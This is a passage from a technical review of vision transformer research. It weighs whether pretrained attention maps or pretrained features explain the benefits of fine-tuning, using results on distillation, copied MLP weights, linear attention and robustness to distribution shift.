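The averages show no effect, but they are very uncertain. Their 95% intervals extend 0.026 to 0.077 in either direction, more than the benefits Guo and colleagues reported or any gap in the completed runs. Ponnock argues that a steady effect of 0.01 would still have shown up as a trend across the four strengths.

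Comparing the weakest and strongest penalties directly gives some support for this, because it leaves out the noisy runs without a penalty. At the common accuracy level, the two differ by less than 0.002 in each seed. This agreement must be partly luck, since at a higher accuracy they differ by 0.018 in one seed. A large effect seems unlikely, but an effect of 0.01 or 0.02 remains possible.

The experiment also tests only one property of attention, the similarity between a map's rows, and only in one direction. The penalty reduced that similarity, which moved the students' maps further from those of fine-tuned models, where it is higher. The experiment therefore can't show whether a student would become more robust if its attention changed in the ways that fine-tuning changes it.

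### Where fine-tuning stays ahead

The small average gap in the completed runs hides large differences between test sets. Ponnock also tested some networks on a version of ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions to ordinary test images. The table gives the share of accuracy each method keeps, averaged over seeds except where only one network was tested:

| Test set | From scratch | Distillation, completed | Fine-tuning |
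|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.390 | 0.500 | 0.491 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.314 | 0.444 | 0.438 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.850 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.722 (one seed) | 0.710 | 0.755 (one seed) |

On renditions and sketches, the distilled students match or slightly outperform the fine-tuned models. On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, they keep no larger a share of their accuracy than networks trained from scratch, although they are more than three points more accurate on ordinary images. If pretrained weights provide some robustness that attention maps don't, the difference is most likely to appear on these two test sets.

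Both results need more data. ImageNet-A covers only 15 of the 100 classes, and each seed's lead of 0.025 to 0.038 has an image-sampling error of about 0.026. The seeds give similar results, but they share the same test images, so their agreement doesn't remove this error. The ImageNet-C comparison includes only one fine-tuned model and one network trained from scratch. A loss of robustness on corrupted images also might not carry over to natural ones. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

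The ImageNet-C result also goes against the idea that stable attention makes a network robust. Ponnock compared each network's attention maps for clean and corrupted versions of an image. The cosine similarity between the maps was 0.81 for distilled students, 0.74 for fine-tuned models and 0.75 for networks trained from scratch. The distilled students had the most stable attention but lost the largest share of their accuracy to corruption.

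### Is the gap at ViT-L explained?

Ponnock suggests that the ViT-L students of 2024 may also have needed more training, and predicts that a longer schedule would shrink their gap. Nobody has reported this experiment. The ViT-S evidence only weakly supports the prediction, because the large gaps there came from interrupted schedules. Li and colleagues trained their distilled student for a full 200 epochs, and its learning rate decayed as planned. That student most closely resembles Ponnock's completed runs, which had little or no gap.

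The ViT-L student also trained for a similar number of steps, about 125,000 compared with about 150,000 for Ponnock's completed students, and it saw several times as many images. It probably trained for four times as many epochs as the fine-tuned model that beat it. A larger network starting from random weights could still need longer training, but Ponnock tested a different claim.

The sizes and patterns of the gaps don't match either. The 2024 gap averages about two points over the four test sets. As a ratio, that is roughly 0.02, about twice the largest gap in Ponnock's completed runs. The 2024 gap is clearest on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where the small distilled students have no deficit. Unfinished training therefore explains most of the gap that Ponnock first measured, but it doesn't yet explain the gap at ViT-L.

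Ponnock claims the measured effect sizes only for this setting, and the study has one author, one teacher and one small dataset. Results can be quite different with other teachers. On both ordinary and shifted images, for instance, DINOv2's students did worse than students trained without a teacher.

Like Li and colleagues, Ponnock attributes the lost robustness to features, but describes the evidence as elimination and intervention rather than direct measurement. The elimination is incomplete because a fine-tuned model differs from a distilled student in both its inherited features and its attention maps, which have moved away from the teacher's to suit classification. Either difference could make the fine-tuned model more robust.

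Li and colleagues had already trained a student that could help separate the two explanations. It copied the fine-tuned model's maps and reached 85.6% on ImageNet without inheriting any features, but the 2024 paper doesn't report its accuracy on the four shifted test sets. If it matched fine-tuning there too, the adapted routing would be enough to explain the missing robustness. If it fell short by as much as the distilled student did, the case for pretrained features would be much stronger.

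## Tests of the feature side: feature distillation and copied MLP weights

Li and colleagues' main result shows that a student can match fine-tuning on ImageNet without the teacher's features, but it doesn't show how a student would do with the features and without the maps. If that student also matched fine-tuning, the maps would be only one of two ways to pass on the same benefit. Researchers have tested the feature side by training students to reproduce a teacher's features and by loading parts of a teacher's weights, usually the MLPs, into otherwise randomly initialized students.

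### Distilling features instead of maps

Li and colleagues tried feature distillation in an appendix. The teacher was again the ViT-L pretrained with MAE. The student learned to classify ImageNet images with an extra loss, the mean squared error between its residual stream output and the teacher's. The student reached 81.3% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for Attention Distillation.

The paper's two versions give different from-scratch accuracies to compare with the 81.3%. The November 2024 version lists 79.7% in this table but 83.0% in its main results. The conference version lists 83.0% in both places, so the 79.7% was almost certainly a mistake. With the corrected figure, matching MAE's features was 1.7 points worse than training from scratch, rather than 1.6 points better.

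The mistake may have affected later work. In May 2026, Qin and colleagues wrote that feature distillation had recovered a small fraction of the benefit of Attention Distillation in 2024. With the misprinted baseline that is true (1.6 of 6.0 points, or 27%), but with the corrected one there was no benefit at all. They then ran their own comparison, with ViT-B students and the short schedule of their benchmark. The table shows the change in accuracy from training the same student from scratch:

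| Teacher and student | Features distilled | Maps distilled |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, plain student | +2.2 | +8.1 |
| DINOv2, plain student | +1.7 | −2.3 |
| DINOv2, student with LayerScale | +5.1 | +9.5 |

With MAE, features bring 27% of the gain that maps bring, and the researchers say this reproduces the 2024 pattern. The ranking is the same, but features helped here, whereas they hurt in 2024. The length of training is a likely reason. After 20 epochs, a ViT-B without a teacher reaches only 69.0%, so almost any sensible guidance helps. A network that trains for much longer can improve past the point where the guidance is useful, and the matching loss then limits its performance.

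Distilling DINOv2's features helped the plain student, whereas transferring its attention maps harmed it, so which method works better depends on the teacher and the student. With the native-component repair, the maps work better again. The repair may help feature distillation less than the table suggests. If LayerScale lowers a ViT-B's from-scratch accuracy by about 3 points, as it does a ViT-S's, then a gain of 5.1 points from that lower baseline gives about 71.1%, compared with 70.7% for the plain student with distilled features.

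### Whether the comparison is fair to features

Li and colleagues attribute the 81.3% to the pretraining task. MAE's features are for reconstructing pixels, and fine-tuning changes them a great deal in the second half of the network, so a student that has to keep them will classify badly. This explanation is convincing, but it also means the experiment tested MAE's features where they suit classification least. "Residual stream output" appears to mean the tokens that leave the last layer, which the student's classifier also reads. The distillation loss would then push those tokens towards reconstruction while the classification loss pushes them to separate the classes.

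When distilling attention, the researchers avoided most of this conflict by using only the first 18 of 24 layers. They don't report matching features only in the lower layers, where the pretrained and fine-tuned models are very similar and the two losses should conflict less. They tried three distillation weights for attention, and the best scored a full point higher than the worst. For feature distillation, they report neither the weight nor the training recipe.

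The attention maps are also a larger target than the features. The maps of 18 layers contain about 11 million numbers per image, compared with about 200,000 (197 × 1,024) for the last layer's tokens. Attention distillation guides the student through most of its depth, while feature distillation seems to guide it only at the last layer.

Feature distillation is also handicapped by the mean squared error, which makes the student match the coordinates of the teacher's features as well as their content. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the student gives them (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The student's vectors are the teacher's rotated by 90 degrees, so a linear classifier could separate the tokens equally well. But the mean squared error is 1, twice what it would be if the student's vectors were all zeros. Matching attention maps doesn't fix the student's coordinates,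 because its query and key matrices can undo any rotation. A learned projection between student and teacher would give feature distillation similar freedom. The image generators trained with HASTE had such a projection, and features worked better than maps for them.

The mismatch between tasks or a lack of tuning explains the poor result better than the student's size does. *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch* (2025) reports that feature matching works well between vision transformers of similar size but often fails when the student is much smaller. Over a whole dataset, the teacher's tokens vary in many directions. The tokens of any one image vary in only a few, which a narrow student with a linear projection should be able to match, but those few change from image to image. Li and colleagues and Qin and colleagues each used a student the same size as its teacher, so this problem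 shouldn't arise in their experiments.

A stronger baseline would also vary the feature-matching method and the layers it is applied to, as work on compression has done. *ViTKD* (2024) tried two general methods on the teacher's last layer, its last six layers and all twelve before designing its own. The 81.3% result shows that one simple way of transferring the MAE teacher's features fails. A similar search with that teacher would show whether 81.3% is near the best accuracy achievable with its features.

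The teacher's original task probably matters more than any of these settings. With DeiT as the teacher, whose features already suit ImageNet, matching the values (a form of feature distillation) did better than Attention Distillation.

### Loading only the MLPs or only the attention weights

Copying weights is a different kind of test because it gives the student a starting point instead of targets. Qin and colleagues copied either the attention blocks or the MLPs of a teacher into a student, left the other blocks random, and trained the whole network on ImageNet. The figures in brackets are differences from the random start.

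| Blocks loaded | DeiT-S | DINOv2-S | CLIP-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.0% | 65.3% | 70.3% |
| Attention only | 71.7% (+5.7) | 63.7% (−1.6) | 69.4% (−0.9) |
| MLPs only | 77.7% (+11.7) | 69.2% (+3.9) | 74.7% (+4.4) |

MLP weights help with all three teachers, while attention weights help only with DeiT. The researchers use this to argue that the problem with DINOv2 and CLIP is their attention. The result also seems to favour features over routing, but the comparison is less direct than it looks from the row labels.

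One reason is that half the weights in an attention block belong to the value and output projections, which compute features. The row for attention therefore combines these with the query and key weights, and no row covers the query and key weights alone.

The MLPs are also twice as large as the attention blocks, with about 14 million weights against 7 million in a ViT-S. With DeiT, the MLP weights bring a gain of 11.7 and the attention weights a gain of 5.7, a ratio of 2.05, so the gains are almost exactly proportional to the number of weights. Gains need not be proportional to size, but this close match means that the larger gain doesn't prove MLPs hold the more valuable knowledge. Size can't explain the results with the other two teachers, whose attention weights do harm.

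DeiT is an odd teacher for this test because it was already trained on the student's task, ImageNet classification, with the same images and labels. DINOv2 and CLIP were trained on other tasks, which is closer to what people usually mean by pretraining, and copying their MLPs adds about 4 points. The DINOv2 gain may be an underestimate, because a plain student without LayerScale starts with MLP outputs of the wrong magnitude unless the researchers multiplied the scale into the copied weights.

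In the baselines, where nothing is loaded, the DeiT-S and DINOv2-S students should be the same network, but their scores differ by 0.7 points and both are above the 63.1% in the main benchmark. Perhaps every student in this experiment received the teacher's remaining weights, such as the patch projection, though this isn't in the paper.

#### Why copied MLPs could help at all

It is not obvious that MLPs should be useful in a random network. Each one learned to process tokens that the teacher's other layers had prepared, and a random student prepares them differently. In *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference*, Qin and colleagues separate two errors. Let M_t and M_s be the MLPs of teacher and student in some layer, and z_t and z_s the tokens that enter them. Then

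M_s(z_s) − M_t(z_t) = [M_s(z_s) − M_t(z_s)] + [M_t(z_s) − M_t(z_t)].

The first bracket is the error from having a different MLP, and the second is the error from feeding it different tokens. Copying the weights makes the first bracket zero at the start of training but does not change the second. For example, suppose the MLP doubles positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If the teacher's input is 3, its output is 6. If the student's input is −1, the copied MLP outputs 0, and the whole error of −6 comes from the difference in inputs.

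So a copied MLP becomes useful only as the rest of the student learns to supply suitable tokens. This may be easier than learning everything at once, because all twelve of the teacher's MLPs read from and write to the same residual stream in the same coordinates, which the student's other weights can also learn to use. Both papers by Qin and colleagues also cite a view from language-model research that an MLP works as a memory of what the network has learned. In this view, the first linear layer compares a token with stored patterns, and the second adds a stored vector for each pattern that matches.

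Copied MLP weights might help simply because trained weights have better statistics than random ones. Trockman and Kolter found something like this for attention, where a formula based on two regularities did as well as copied weights. To test this for MLPs, researchers could shuffle the numbers within each copied matrix or load the MLPs in the wrong layer order. If the gain survived, it would have little to do with learned features. Neither paper reports such a control.

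### Copied weights under linear attention

Qin and colleagues took up copied weights again in September 2026, in students whose attention uses a different formula. Softmax attention compares every token with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the number of tokens. Linear attention replaces the exponential in the softmax with a simpler function φ, which it applies to queries and keys separately:

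φ(Q)(φ(K)^T V), with each row divided by its entry in φ(Q)(φ(K)^T 1).

The 1 stands for a column of ones, and the division makes the weights in each row add up to 1. Since the network can multiply φ(K)^T by V first, it never computes the table of token pairs. For a head with 64-entry vectors, this takes about a third as many multiplications as using the table when there are 197 tokens, and one sixty-fourth as many when there are 4,096.

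The same queries and keys give different maps under the two formulas. For the earlier scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the softmax gives weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If φ is ReLU and no query or key has a negative entry, the linear weights are the scores divided by their sum, or (0.74, 0.26, 0). Doubling the queries sharpens the softmax weights to about (0.91, 0.07, 0.02) but leaves the linear weights unchanged. A network trained with the softmax can control how focused its attention is through the size of its queries, and it loses that control under this form of linear attention.

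The paper covers five kinds of linear attention. The ReLU version is the simplest to follow. The most distant from the softmax is TTT, which fits a small network to each image's keys and values with one gradient step and then applies it to the queries, so it has no attention map. The researchers started students from DeiT's attention weights, its MLPs, all its weights or none, and then trained every weight. They also ran each version with a distillation loss, the mean squared error between the outputs of the student's and the teacher's attention in every layer. The ImageNet results for ViT-B after 300 epochs are:

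| Weights copied from DeiT-B | ReLU | ReLU, distilled | TTT | TTT, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 79.4% | 82.2% | 82.3% |
| Attention | 75.6% | 79.9% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| MLPs | 80.2% | 81.4% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| All | 80.8% | 82.0% | 83.1% | 83.2% |

The standard deviations over three seeds are 0.1 or 0.2 points. DeiT-B itself, with softmax attention, has 81.8%.

In the ReLU students, copied MLPs close 70% of the gap between the random start and DeiT-B, while copied attention weights widen it. Distilling the attention closes 55% of the gap without any copied weights and 92% with copied MLPs. With TTT, the random start already beats DeiT-B, and copied MLPs add another 0.7 points. The researchers' advice, summarized in the paper's title, is to copy the MLPs, which work the same way in both networks, and distill the attention, which works differently. They note that LiT, a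 method for converting image generators to linear attention, likewise loads all the pretrained weights except those of the attention.

The best students surpass DeiT-B, partly because of extra training. A student that loads DeiT's weights starts with what DeiT learned from ImageNet's labels, then trains on those labels for another 300 epochs. DeiT-B's 81.8% is its original accuracy, apparently without further training.

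#### Does the formula explain the failure?

The researchers call attention weights operator-specific, meaning they lose their value when the formula changes. The argument about queries and keys makes that plausible, but the experiment lacks a control, a softmax student that loads the same attention weights and trains for the same 300 epochs. DeiT's attention weights did add 5.7 points to a softmax ViT-S in the May study, though that network was much smaller and seems to have trained for only 20 epochs. An early gain like that could disappear over 300 epochs under any formula.

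The copied attention weights also face unfamiliar inputs, a problem separate from the formula. In a further ablation with ReLU students, loading the attention weights alone lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, but loading them in addition to the MLP weights raises it by 0.5 points, from 80.2% to 80.7%. (The patch projection, position embeddings and class token together add only 0.1 points more, for a total of 80.8%.) The formula is the same in both cases, so whether the attention weights help or hurt depends on whether the MLP weights are also copied. The copied MLPs probably make the student's tokens more like the teacher's, so that the query and key matrices can respond to some of the features they were trained on.

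How much the attention weights help these students depends on which features come with them, so it is hard to credit the benefit to any one component.

#### What distilled attention outputs contain

The September paper describes the distillation loss as a way to recover the teacher's routing. But the loss transfers more than Attention Distillation does, because the outputs also depend on the values, which are features.

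A comparison of the two losses suggests that the routing accounts for most of the effect. Qin and colleagues tried matching maps instead of outputs for three kinds of linear attention on three datasets. The best results were about equal for ReLU and the similar ELU version. Matching maps did worse for InLine, whose attention weights can be negative, which is understandable because softmax maps have no negative entries. However, these students started with DeiT's attention weights, which included some of its value projections.

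The best loss weights in the comparison were around 50 for outputs and in the thousands or more for maps. Maps need larger weights because their entries average 1/197, or about 0.005, which makes the squared errors tiny. A researcher who used the same weight for both would wrongly conclude that maps are useless as targets. The 2024 feature baseline could have been affected by a similar mistake, since the paper doesn't show how its weight was chosen.

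### Gains that overlap

The ReLU results for ImageNet cover every combination of distilled attention and copied MLPs. Distilled attention alone adds 2.9 points and copied MLPs alone add 3.7, but together they add only 4.9 rather than the sum of 6.6. About 1.7 points can come from either component, so they can't be attributed to one in particular.

The overlap is often larger in other tasks. The researchers fine-tuned their ImageNet-trained networks for object detection on COCO and for semantic segmentation on ADE20K, which requires assigning every pixel to a class. The segmentation score, mIoU, measures how well the predicted regions cover the true ones.

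| Student and task | Neither | Attention distilled | MLPs copied | Both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, COCO (box AP) | 34.0 | 36.2 | 41.4 | 42.2 | 1.4 |
| ReLU, ADE20K (mIoU) | 34.9 | 40.7 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 4.1 |
| TTT, COCO (box AP) | 36.4 | 40.5 | 42.9 | 43.2 | 3.8 |
| TTT, ADE20K (mIoU) | 35.1 | 44.5 | 44.3 | 46.7 | 7.0 |

The last column is the sum of the two separate gains minus the joint gain. In the last row, distilled attention alone adds 9.4 points and copied MLPs alone add 9.2, but together they add only 11.6. Someone who ran only one of these experiments would therefore correctly report either that attention supplies 81% of the joint benefit or that the MLPs supply 79%.

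The same row shows that ImageNet accuracy can miss a large improvement in segmentation. Distilling attention into a TTT student raised its ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 points, which is within the noise, but raised its segmentation score by 9.4 points.

For detection, copied MLP weights help both kinds of students clearly more than distilled attention does. This agrees with the 2024 result on COCO, where attention maps alone closed a smaller share of the gap than on ImageNet.

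Scarce training data seems to have a similar effect. Qin and colleagues also trained smaller students on six smaller datasets. Attention weights plus distilled attention closed most of the gap to a fine-tuned softmax network on every dataset except Flowers, which has 1,020 training photographs for 102 classes. A larger gap remained on Flowers, and one kind of student did worse with distillation than without it. The researchers think ten photographs per class are too few to learn good features from, even when the attention is right. The losses on iNaturalist in 2024 may have the same cause. Copied MLPs raised accuracy far above the random start on all six datasets, including Flowers.

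### Sufficient and necessary

Li and colleagues hypothesize that pretrained attention maps are sufficient and that pretrained features are not necessary. Here, something is sufficient if a student that receives nothing else from the teacher matches fine-tuning, and necessary if no student can match fine-tuning without it. Under these definitions, the second claim follows from the first, because a student that reaches 85.7% with only the maps has done so without inherited features. One successful experiment therefore supports both claims for that teacher and task.

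Even if the maps alone are sufficient, the features alone could be too. The baseline reaches 83.0%, and a student given only the maps reaches 85.7%. If a student given only the features also reached 85.7%, each would account for 100% of the gap and neither would be necessary. Subtracting the maps' share from 100% therefore doesn't give the features' share.

The 2024 paper concludes that attention patterns are "the key factor behind much of the effectiveness of pre-training". This goes beyond showing that attention maps are sufficient. It compares them with features, so features need a fair test too. For the MAE teacher, the evidence on features consists mainly of the 81.3% from feature distillation and the 84.4% from copying values, which closed half the gap. Feature distillation is a weak baseline, and copying values restricts what the student's own MLPs can do. Students that started from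 MAE's own weights and also received its maps show that features add little once the maps are there. This doesn't settle the comparison, because it would also be true if maps and features were interchangeable.

The results for copied weights aren't directly comparable with those for maps either. Training changes the copied MLP weights after initialization, whereas the teacher supplies new maps for every training image. So when copied attention weights fail and copied MLP weights succeed, this is little evidence about maps, and it doesn't contradict the 2024 result. The September paper makes the same point about its own experiments.

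A student with copied maps also depends indirectly on the teacher's features, because the teacher needed them to compute the maps. Nobody has found a way to produce equally good maps without such features. Fixed attention patterns were enough for the LEGO puzzles, but a ViT-L given maps averaged over images did worse than one trained from scratch.

Conversely, part of the gain from copying MLPs may come from better routing, because the student computes its queries and keys from tokens that those MLPs have shaped. Comparing the student's attention maps with the teacher's would help show how large that part is, but Qin and colleagues don't report this comparison.

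A direct test would copy the MLPs, value and output projections, and normalization from the MAE ViT-L, the teacher in the original claim, into a student with randomly initialized queries and keys, then train it on ImageNet with a good recipe for 200 epochs. If the student reached about 85.7%, features would also be sufficient, and the 2024 result would describe one of two ways to reach that accuracy. A result near 83.0% would be much better evidence for routing than any failure of feature distillation. The student's accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch would also show whether inherited features restore the robustness that the distilled ViT-L lacked.
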